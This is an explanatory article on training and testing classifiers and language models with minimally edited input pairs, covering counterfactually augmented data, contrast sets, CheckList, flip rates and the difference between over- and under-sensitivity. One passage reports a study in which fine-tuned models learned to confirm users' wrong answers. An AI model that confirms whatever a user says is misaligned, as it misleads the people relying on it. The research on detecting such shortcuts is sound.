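# Training models on changes that should and should not alter a decision

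## What are label-changing and label-preserving edits, and why train on them?

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples, which often fit more than one rule. To help a model learn the right one, researchers sometimes train it on pairs of nearly identical inputs, where the small difference changes the correct answer in some pairs but not in others. Much of the early work was on programs that classify text, such as by judging whether a film review is favourable. By 2026 researchers had also applied the method to general-purpose language models. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes training on matched prompts that differ in details such as a person's demographic group, which ought to affect some answers and not others.

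The simplest case is a classifier, a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels a review "positive" or "negative". In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews, changing only what was necessary. One reviewer complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, so the correct label went from negative to positive. The original and the edited copy form a label-changing pair, or sensitivity pair.

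Changing "sports movie" to "horror movie" in the same complaint leaves the correct label negative, because the reviewer still hates the scene. The two versions form a label-preserving pair, also called an invariance pair. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses the latter term for two inputs with the same label and the same class-relevant features.

Neither edit changes more than two words, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the label should change. That depends on which features the edit changes. The word "worst" and the star rating are relevant features, meaning that the correct label depends on them. Genre is not relevant to sentiment. But if the horror films in a collection happen to be bad, genre will correlate with the label in the training data without determining it, which makes it a spurious feature. Kaushik and colleagues explain the distinction in terms of intervention,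 calling a feature spurious if changing it would leave the label as fitting as before. Which features are relevant depends on the task, so a program that sorts reviews by genre should use "horror" and ignore "worst".

### Why ordinary training data leave the question open

Suppose a training set has 500 negative film reviews, all about horror films, and 500 positive ones, none about horror films. A model could label all thousand correctly by using either the reviewer's verdict or the genre. Another thousand reviews from the same source would have the same pattern, so training on them would not help. Testing the model on held-back reviews would not show which rule it had learned, because they would have the same pattern too. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a setting "underspecified" when several features each allow 100% accuracy on the training set. The right feature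 depends on what people want the model for, which is not in the data.

Real datasets are rarely so clean, but some have gaps of this sort. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) describe one in SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where the second sentence follows from the first. The test set has the same gap as the training set, so a model that exploits it gets a misleadingly high score.

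Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, built such gaps on purpose. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task) on about 2,000 restaurant reviews, keeping only positive reviews that mention "ambiance" and negative ones that do not. The models learned to predict a positive rating whenever "ambiance" appeared. Another experiment used only about 20 examples, in which a user works out a greatest common divisor correctly and the model confirms the answer. Those examples fit both the rule "confirm correct answers" and the rule "confirm whatever the user says", and the fine-tuned models confirmed wrong answers as well. Africa and Mani excluded any run in which the flaw failed to appear, so the experiments show that models can learn these shortcuts, but not how often they do.

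A model may settle on the spurious feature even when the relevant one fits just as well, partly because the spurious one may be easier to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small neural network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (exclusive-or, or XOR), so neither entry predicts the label on its own. The third entry is irrelevant, but it agrees with the label in all but a small fraction of the examples. The network learns the third entry first, and the more weight that entry gains, the slower the network learns the true rule. If the fraction of exceptions shrinks fast enough as the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut holds and to zero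 where it fails, even with enough data to learn the true rule had the shortcut been absent. For a constant fraction of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut too.

The shortcuts a model learns also depend partly on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports experiments in which training runs that differed only in random seed produced models with different shortcuts.

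### What an edited pair adds

Adding one edited copy to the thousand reviews is enough to distinguish the genre rule from the verdict rule, which the original reviews could not do. If a worker rewrites a damning review of a horror film as praise for the same film, the genre rule gives both versions the same label, so it must get one of them wrong, while the verdict rule gets both right.

Ordinary data contain this kind of evidence only where a cue appears with the "wrong" label. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method that uses these examples to find shortcuts in text classifiers. It measures how often a classifier still predicts the cue's usual label in them, and compares that with how often it predicts the same label when the cue is absent. People can create such examples deliberately by editing texts so that the correct label changes.

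Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, worked out the effect for a linear model, and the calculation is short enough to follow with numbers. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model has a relevant feature and a spurious feature, and in the training data each is a noisy copy of the label, with a normal distribution centred on *y* times its mean μ. The model predicts the label as a weighted sum of the two features. The weights that minimise the squared error are

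*w* = Cov(*x*, *x*)⁻¹ μ,

where Cov(*x*, *x*) is the covariance matrix of the features. Set both means and both noise variances to 1. The matrix then has 2s on its diagonal and 1s off it, and each feature gets a weight of 1/3. Nothing in the formula marks either of them as spurious.

We now add a label-changing copy of every example. The ideal edit moves the relevant feature by −2μ*y*, to where the opposite class lies, and leaves the spurious feature unchanged. The spurious feature tends to share the label's sign in the originals and to have the opposite sign in the copies, so its correlation with the label is zero over the combined data. The weights become 1/2 for the relevant feature and 0 for the spurious one, so the model learns to ignore the spurious feature without any label-preserving pairs.

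Kaushik and colleagues found a similar effect with the film reviews, at least in simple linear classifiers. Words like "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting sentiment once the training data included the edited copies, because the workers had left those words in place. But the calculation assumes that the editors change *every* relevant feature. If they always leave one unchanged when the label flips, as they do with genre, the model learns to ignore that feature too.

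In a label-preserving pair, the genre changes but the label does not, so a model that goes by genre gets one of the two versions wrong. Such a pair cannot show the model which features to use instead. Dong and Qin (2026) describe an extreme case in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*. They study networks that solve problems on graphs (points joined by lines), and consider a hypothetical network that is accurate on unedited graphs but ignores anything attached to them. It does well on both of the usual measures, which are accuracy on unedited graphs and keeping the same answer when irrelevant material is attached. But it also keeps the same answer when the attached material makes that answer wrong.

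### Over-sensitive and under-sensitive models

It helps to picture all possible reviews spread out in a space, with similar ones close together. The correct labels divide this space into regions, and the border between the regions is the true decision boundary. The classifier's outputs divide the same space, not necessarily in the same places. A label-changing pair consists of two neighbouring points on opposite sides of the true boundary, while both points of a label-preserving pair lie on the same side. Training on the first kind pushes the model's boundary to pass between the two points, and training on the second kind pushes it not to. (The contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues propose use mostly label-changing edits for testing a model rather than training it.)

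Where the two boundaries differ, a model can make two kinds of error. Here, *f*(*x*) is the model's output on an input *x*, *O*(*x*) is the correct answer, and *x*′ is the edited input.

- The model is over-sensitive if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) although *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*): its output changes when the correct answer has not.
- The model is under-sensitive if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) although *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*): its output stays put when the correct answer has changed.

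A model can be too sensitive to label-preserving edits and not sensitive enough to label-changing ones, even on the same input. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give an example from BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions. Two questions both asked for the difference between analog and digital systems, and the model correctly called them duplicates with 92.2% confidence. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in one question made the model switch to "non-duplicate" with 92.3% confidence. Changing "difference" to "sameness", which reverses the question, left the answer at "duplicate" and raised the model's confidence to 97.6%. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that image classifiers were also too sensitive to changes that did not matter for the task and too invariant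 to many that did.

Neither error is rare. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, which should not affect sentiment, and three commercial sentiment services changed their output in 7.0%, 14.8% and 20.8% of cases. They also took pairs of duplicate questions and changed a person's name in only one of the two. Two fine-tuned language models still classified the pairs as duplicates in 30.1% and 35.1% of cases. The researchers designed these tests to find faults, so the rates do not describe everyday use.

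These two errors have several names. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wrote of models that are "overly sensitive" or "overly stable". Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, call the errors oversensitivity and undersensitivity. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, trained dialogue systems on both kinds of edit, which they called should-not-change (such as turning "She bought a bike" into "She purchased a bicycle") and should-change (such as turning "install" into "uninstall").

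Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail, uses another set of names. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call an adversarial example sensitivity-based when the edit preserves the label but the model's output changes, and invariance-based when the edit changes the label but the output stays the same. In their invariance-based example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the model still classifies it as a 3. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) calls the sensitivity-based kind "perturbation-based". Chen, Ji and Evans found these terms confusing, so they introduced "fickle" for the sensitivity-based kind and "obstinate" for the invariance-based kind.

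| | Output changes, correct answer does not | Correct answer changes, output does not |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description of the model | over-sensitive | under-sensitive |
| Jia and Liang | overly sensitive | overly stable |
| Niu and Bansal | over-sensitivity, which should-not-change edits expose | over-stability, which should-change edits expose |
| Jacobsen | perturbation-based adversarial example | invariance-based adversarial example |
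| Tramèr and colleagues | sensitivity-based adversarial example | invariance-based adversarial example |
| Welbl and colleagues | oversensitivity | undersensitivity |
| Chen and colleagues | fickle adversarial example | obstinate adversarial example |
| Pair that trains against the error | label-preserving (invariance) pair | label-changing (sensitivity) pair |

The term "sensitivity" is attached to opposite kinds of edits in the literatures on adversarial examples and training pairs. A sensitivity-based adversarial example exposes a model that is too sensitive by using an edit that preserves the correct answer, while a sensitivity pair trains a model to be more sensitive by using an edit that changes it. "Invariance" can cause the same confusion, since an invariance-based adversarial example contains the kind of edit found in a sensitivity pair. Checking whether the correct answer changed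 is a more reliable way to identify the edit than going by its name.

### The main question

Pairs take money and effort to make (Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents for each revision), so it matters whether one kind is enough. The linear calculation gives some reason to think that label-changing pairs are enough, since the spurious feature lost all its weight even though no editor had touched it. But in a training set made only of such pairs, every small edit flips the answer. A model might learn from this which words to rely on, but it could also learn that any small difference is a reason to switch, and the training set would contain no pair to correct it. Does training only on label-changing pairs leave a model over-sensitive, and does training only on label-preserving pairs leave it under-sensitive?

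## How can one tell whether a model reacts to the right changes?

Researchers need to measure over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity separately to find out what each kind of pair teaches. Edited test examples work better for this than ordinary held-out ones, but most tests that use them detect only one of the two errors.

### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues proposed that the people who build a dataset should edit some of its test examples by hand, usually in ways that change the correct answer. They did this for ten existing datasets, on tasks from judging film reviews to parsing sentences. The editors were researchers who knew the task well and in most cases had built the dataset. They wrote the edits without using a model, to avoid targeting the quirks of one system. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits.

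The edited versions of one test example form a contrast set. In one set, the original example pairs two photographs with a true sentence about two chow dogs standing face to face. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the sentence false. A model's contrast consistency is the percentage of sets for which it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

Gardner and colleagues tested models that were at or near the best of their time. These are five of the ten results, in per cent:

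| Task and dataset | Original test set | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Sentences about pairs of photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Attaching a phrase to the right word (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

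The edited examples were not much harder for people. On film reviews, researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. Their largest drop across the four datasets they tried was 6.8 points.

The last row of the table is a clear case of under-sensitivity. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". There are only two plausible attachments, so a consistency of 17.3% means the parser almost always chose the same one, whatever came after "with".

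Contrast sets are much worse at detecting over-sensitivity. Nearly all the edits change the correct answer, so a film-review classifier that gets every original right and switches its answer after any edit would score 100% on consistency. More generally, Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can reveal a misplaced decision boundary but cannot confirm a correct one, because nobody can write out every nearby input.

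They also kept the contrast sets out of training, since a model might learn new shortcuts from the edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) give some reason for this caution in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. They trained sentiment classifiers on label-changing copies written by either crowd workers or a language model. The classifiers trained on the crowd workers' copies did better on other human-written edits but worse on most of the tests that didn't use film reviews. Howard and colleagues suggest that the advantage on human-written edits may arise because the training and test edits were similar.

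Newer models do better on some contrast sets. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) tested Flan-T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and found large gains in consistency on four of the original datasets, though the resulting score was high only on film reviews. On DROP, *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports a consistency of 53.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 35.5% for Meta's Llama 3.3. The model in the table reached 39.0%, but it had trained on DROP itself. Much stronger models have appeared since o3-mini came out in January 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

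### CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues modelled their testing method, CheckList, on the way engineers test software. In an invariance test, the tester makes an edit that should not change the label, such as swapping place names in tweets to airlines, and expects the same prediction. In a directional test, the tester makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. When the researchers added such negative phrases, the score from Google's sentiment service rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

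Both tests compare two outputs, so they work on unlabelled text and are easy to run on a large scale. But a model passes an invariance test if it gives the same wrong answer twice. A model that ignores "You are lame." also passes the directional test, because its score has not gone up. To catch under-sensitivity, the tester has to require a change in the output, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they altered a name in one of two duplicate questions.

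A model can be accurate on a standard test and still fail these tests. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models to spot duplicate questions. All had over 89% accuracy on the standard test set, but scores on CheckList's tests for the same task were as low as 51%. Larger models generally did better, though the improvement levelled off.

Some recent work tests only for over-sensitivity. *Brittlebench* (2026) describes a benchmark that adds typos, paraphrases and padding to prompts and measures how much performance changes. An edit qualifies only if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and keeps all the information needed to find it.

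### Flip rate and attack success rate

Two edits can have opposite effects on two test examples and leave accuracy where it was. To avoid missing this, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, count each example whose answer goes from correct to incorrect (C→I) or from incorrect to correct (I→C):

flip rate = (*n*(C→I) + *n*(I→C)) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of edited examples. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not count as a flip.

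They applied this to logic problems, using software to change one logical relation at a time (such as "to the left of" to "to the right of") and work out whether the solution had changed. On the FOLIO dataset, Google's Gemma3-27B was 81.2% accurate before any edit and 82.1% accurate after one edit that left the solution unchanged. But its answers flipped on 16.2% of the edited problems, with gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelling out.

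Thatikonda and colleagues counted how often a model still gave the old answer after label-changing edits. On FOLIO, Gemma3-27B did so in 27.5% of cases and Llama3-8B in 42.0%. Qwen3-4B did so in only 15.9%, but its accuracy still fell by 22.7 points. They think it may have had trouble with the reasoning rather than simply repeating the original answer. Because a model can react to an edit and still be wrong, Dong and Qin count responses and correct responses separately.

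Flip rate describes what happens under a given set of edits. Attack success rate describes what happens when a program searches for an edit that will make the model fail. If *C* is the set of inputs that the model classifies correctly and *x*′ is the edited version that the search finds for *x*, then

attack success rate = (number of *x* in *C* with *f*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*)) / |*C*|.

The formula compares the new output with the old correct answer, which makes sense only if the edit didn't change the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues checked this for five attack programs by having GPT-4 relabel the edited texts. They estimate that GPT-4 was wrong 10–20% of the time. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, three of the programs changed the correct answer in about 40% of cases on average, and a fourth did so even more often. If a model responds to one of these edits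 by giving the new correct answer, the formula counts it as fooled, so a high attack success rate can come partly from correct responses.

Gupta and colleagues proposed a stricter count, which includes an edit only if it preserves the label and gets past a detector of tampered text. Under this count, the success rate of one attack on the language model GPT-2 XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. Some of that drop is due to the detector, which they had trained on the same attack.

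### A joint score

Suppose we have 100 damning film reviews that a classifier correctly labels "negative". We make two copies of each. In one we change the genre, so the correct label is still negative, and in the other we turn the verdict into praise. Pairing each copy with its original gives 100 label-preserving pairs and 100 label-changing pairs.

For the label-changing pairs, the score is the number in which the output changes. For the label-preserving pairs, it is the number in which the output stays the same. We can also look at each original together with its two copies, as a triplet, and count the triplets in which the model gets all three right. This is the joint score. Five imaginary classifiers would do as follows:

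| Classifier | Label-changing pairs right | Label-preserving pairs right | Average | Triplets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always answers "negative" | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| B: switches at any edit | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| C: switches at any edit to a long review, never for a short one | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D: handles both edits correctly for half the reviews and gets both wrong for the rest | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
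| E: a mixed case | 80 | 70 | 75 | 50 to 70 |

(Half of the reviews are long.) A, B, C and D have the same average, although they behave very differently. Reporting the two pair scores separately distinguishes A from B, but not C from D. Only the joint score shows that C never distinguishes an edit that matters from one that does not, while D does so for half the reviews.

E's pair scores only narrow the joint score to a range. E gets 20 label-changing pairs and 30 label-preserving pairs wrong. If the 20 reviews in the first group are all in the second group too, 30 triplets fail and the joint score is 70. If no review is in both groups, 50 triplets fail and the joint score is 50. In general, with pair scores *s* and *i* out of 100, the joint score lies between *s* + *i* − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *s* and *i*.

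Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, did a similar calculation for contrast sets made of one original and one edited copy. With 100 such sets and 150 of the 200 answers correct, a model can get anywhere from 50 to 75 sets entirely right. They therefore propose relative consistency, the probability that a model with the same number of correct answers, distributed at random across the sets, would have a consistency no higher than the one observed. In their example, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while one with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has a relative consistency of only 37.1%. The second model is still the better one to use, but it gets fewer sets entirely right than a random distribution of its correct answers usually would. The calculation treats all examples as equally difficult, although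 real examples vary in difficulty.

The CondaQA dataset already allows a joint score of this kind. It contains questions about passages containing a negation, and each passage comes with three edited versions. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), one edit paraphrases the negation and keeps the meaning, while the other two change the meaning by altering what the negation applies to or by removing it. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions, but a guitar and a car survive. In an edited version, the guitar is destroyed too, which changes the answer to whether he could use it afterwards.

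Gill and colleagues report that people answered a question correctly for all four versions of the passage 81.6% of the time, compared with 48.5% for Llama 3.3 and 45.9% for o3-mini. Llama's scores were higher when it had to be correct on only the original and one edited version: 76.5% with the paraphrase, 67.3% with the negation removed and 62.8% with its scope altered. Some of this difference arises because four correct answers are harder to get than two.

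A joint score can still mislead if its two edits differ too much in form. Dong and Qin trained a graph network to ignore material attached to a graph by a single link, which never affects the correct answer. They then tested it with two edits that do affect the answer. When they attached material by two links, the network responded in 66.0–79.0% of cases, depending on the training method, down from 97.6% before the training. When they changed a number inside the original graph, the response rate stayed near 99.5%. A joint score that used only the second edit would have missed the drop. The same mistake with film reviews would be to train a classifier to ignore single-word swaps, then test its sensitivity only with rewritten paragraphs.

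### When average accuracy hides a growing error

If a fraction *p* of the test pairs are label-changing, average accuracy is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*i*, where *s* is accuracy on those pairs and *i* is accuracy on the rest. A large gain in *s* can outweigh a loss in *i*, and this happens more easily as *p* increases.

The same thing can happen with ordinary test examples. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to detect sexism, with and without label-changing copies in the training data. They tested it on sexist and harmless tweets that contain gendered words. With the copies, the model's F1 score (which combines the share of sexist tweets it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, averaged over both classes) rose from 0.57 to 0.65. The share of sexist tweets it missed fell from 64% to 33%, but the share of harmless tweets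 it flagged rose from 16% to 37%.

On 100 sexist and 100 harmless tweets, those rates would give 120 correct answers without the copies (60%) and 130 with them (65%). If only 5 in every 100 tweets were sexist, the same rates would make accuracy fall from about 82% to 63%.

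## What does a model learn from label-changing edits alone?

A counterfactually augmented data (CAD) training set combines original examples with minimally edited copies whose labels have flipped. As the linear calculation showed, a model trained on CAD can learn to ignore whatever the editors left unchanged, whether or not it is relevant. On some tasks, the edited copies help no more than the same number of ordinary examples.

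### The film-review experiment

Kaushik and colleagues required crowd workers to reverse each review's verdict, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Many workers did more than swap adjectives. Some added sarcastic quotation marks, and one changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". The researchers read every edit and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. This left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

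They then trained several classifiers on the originals, the edited copies or both. These are the results for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), here a simple linear classifier that gives each word a weight. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Training reviews | SVM, original tests | SVM, edited tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
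| 1,707 edited copies | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both together (about 3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because the training sets are the same size. With CAD, the SVM did 1.4 points worse on original reviews and 33 points better on edited ones. BERT did 1.7 points worse and 9 points better.

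Because the training and test edits were similar, tests on other kinds of text are better evidence of what a model learned. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on CAD, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original examples. On tweets the scores were 82.9% and 79.3%, and on Yelp reviews 89.4% and 85.3%. Across five types of classifier and these three sources, training on CAD gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons.

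### How flipped copies cancel a shortcut

Label-changing edits alone might teach a model to ignore an irrelevant feature because they can remove its correlation with the label. Suppose genre "matches" the verdict in 900 of 1,000 film reviews, meaning that a horror film gets a bad review or another film gets a good one. Workers edit a copy of every review to flip the verdict and leave the genre alone. The copies of the 900 matching reviews don't match, and the copies of the other 100 do. Genre now matches the verdict in 1,000 of the 2,000 reviews, so it no longer helps to predict the label.

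When each review is paired with an edited version that has the opposite label, all the unedited text appears once under each label. A feature of that text therefore matches the label in exactly one of the two versions, regardless of the percentage of original reviews in which it matched. Label-changing pairs thus already teach the model some invariance to the unedited text.

The edited copies alone would not have this effect. Genre matches the verdict in only 10% of them, so a model trained only on them could learn the reverse association between genre and verdict. This may partly explain why the SVM trained only on edited copies classified just 58.3% of the original reviews correctly.

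The cancellation also depends on careful editing. If workers also switched the genre in a random 200 of the 1,000 copies, 260 copies would match instead of 100, and the overall figure would be 58%.

Kaushik and colleagues also edited examples from SNLI. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, which follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Many hypotheses reveal the label on their own. A small neural network trained on the whole dataset, but given only the hypotheses, labeled 69.0% of test examples correctly.

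Workers rewrote each premise to fit each of the two other labels, so the same hypothesis appeared under all three. They also rewrote each hypothesis while keeping the premise. The same kind of network scored 44.0% when trained on the hypotheses from 8,300 original and edited examples, compared with 60.2% when trained on those from 8,300 ordinary examples. Always giving the most common label would score 34.7%.

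### Comparison with more ordinary data

If an edited copy takes as long to write as a new example, CAD has to work better than an equal amount of ordinary data to be worth collecting. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each of three datasets: 1,700 SNLI examples, the same examples plus their edited copies (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They then evaluated the models on MNLI, which poses the same task with texts from other sources.

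Adding the edited copies to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but 8,300 ordinary examples worked at least as well. Huang and colleagues suggest that the copies helped by making the wording more varied, and the ordinary examples were more varied still. The originals contained 21,500 different four-word sequences, the combined set 42,500, and the ordinary set 60,200.

The copies hurt performance on one test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This introduces a negative word but leaves the correct answer unchanged. The model trained on CAD did worse than the one trained on ordinary examples, and even than the one trained on only the 1,700 originals.

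Negative words already tend to go with contradiction in SNLI, and Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened this link. Joshi and He confirmed that hypotheses with a negative word were more often contradictions in CAD than in the originals. At equal training size, CAD lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on the "false is not true" test, and from 63.3% to 55.7% on ordinary MNLI examples that contain a negative word but no contradiction.

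Flipped copies can't cancel this shortcut, because the negative words are among the things the editors changed. A similar shortcut may explain why Sen and colleagues' sexism detector flagged more harmless tweets after training on edited copies.

### Relevant features that nobody edited

The counting argument applies to every feature that the editors leave alone, including the relevant ones. In an example from Joshi and He, the premise is that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis produces a contradiction, and so does changing "two" to "three". If the editors always change the verb, the word "two" appears equally often under both labels, and a model can learn to ignore it.

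We can use their linear model to estimate roughly how much harm this does. The earlier calculation had only one relevant feature, but now there are two, *x*₁ and *x*₂, along with a spurious feature *s*. In the original data, each of the three equals the label *y* (+1 or −1) plus independent noise with variance 1. As before, we choose the weights that minimise the squared error.

Without edited copies, the three features look exactly alike, and each gets a weight of 1/4.

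A complete edit moves both *x*₁ and *x*₂ by −2*y*. The weights on *x*₁, *x*₂ and *s* become 1/3, 1/3 and 0, so *s* loses all its weight, as in the earlier calculation.

An incomplete edit changes only *x*₁. Like *s*, *x*₂ now keeps its value while the label flips, so its correlations with the label and with *x*₁ both average out to zero. The weights become 1/2, 0 and 0, so the model ignores the relevant feature *x*₂ as well as the spurious feature *s*.

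If the model predicts the label that has the same sign as its weighted sum, the accuracy works out as follows:

| Training data | Weights on *x*₁, *x*₂, *s* | *s* as in training | *s* unrelated to the label | *s* reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edited copies | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Complete edits | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Incomplete edits | 1/2, 0, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

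Incomplete edits help the model if the shortcut reverses, but if the shortcut merely stops working, the model does better when trained without edited copies.

Joshi and He prove a more general result for test data in which the spurious features are unrelated to the label. They measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and that of the right classifier. The squared means of the relevant features add up to 1, as do those of the spurious features, and all the noise variances are 1. Let *a* be the part of the relevant total that belongs to the edited features. Without edited copies, the error is 1/6. With incomplete edits, it is

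(1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)),

which is larger than 1/6 whenever *a* is below 1/2. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.77, but their proof leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited relevant features. Including it gives the formula above and a threshold of 1/2. Either way, editing too few of the relevant features can be worse than editing none.

*Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023) introduces the name "myopia" for this effect. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, use it to explain why CAD helps more with film reviews than with SNLI. They treat a classifier's weights as an arrow and measure how closely it points in the same direction as the right classifier's. Let *E*, *U* and *S* be the lengths of the parts of the arrow that belong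 to the edited relevant features, the unedited relevant features and the spurious features. The cosine of the angle between the two arrows is

- 1 / √(1 + *S*² / (*E*² + *U*²)) without edited copies, and
- 1 / √(1 + *U*² / *E*²) with them.

So CAD gives the better direction when *U*²/*E*² is smaller than *S*²/(*E*² + *U*²). Fan and colleagues argue that sentiment depends on relatively few features, and an editor who reverses a review is likely to change most of them, which makes *U* small. In SNLI, changing one word can turn an entailment into a contradiction while leaving many other relevant words unchanged.

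### Tests on real edits

Joshi and He checked the prediction by sorting the crowd workers' edits into types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI examples plus 700 edited copies of a single type, then tested it on edits of every type. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary examples. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on changed quantities | Tested on changed negations |
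|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Models trained on replaced words or insertions did better on the same type of edit and worse on the other types shown. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because that category also includes many single-word changes.

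The effect was less consistent on BoolQ, the dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where training on replaced words also raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. On SNLI, the harm mostly disappeared when edited copies made up only 10% of the 7,000 training examples. The ordinary examples were presumably enough to keep the model using the features that the editors had not changed.

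On MNLI, CAD did better than the same number of ordinary examples only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With the full SNLI edits, BERT did about equally well on CAD and on ordinary data (60.2% and 59.7%), but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, did worse on CAD (70.0%, compared with 73.8% on ordinary data). Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison suggests that CAD helps less with a model that has already learned more about language.

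### Changing the loss

One response is to keep the label-changing pairs and change how the model learns from them. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which penalises a model for giving the correct label a low probability. Putting more weight on the edited features, which differ between the two versions of a text, can improve both predictions at once. But the unedited features are the same in both versions, so if putting more weight on them improves one prediction, it worsens the other.

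PairCFR adds a contrastive loss, which acts on the model's internal representations of the texts. It pulls together the representations of examples that share a label and pushes apart those of examples that don't. Each example has to move away from its own edited copy, but also from unrelated texts with a different label. Those texts differ from it in many ways, so the model has a reason to use the unedited words too. The total loss is

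*L* = λ*L*(contrastive) + (1 − λ)*L*(cross-entropy),

where λ sets the balance between the two parts.

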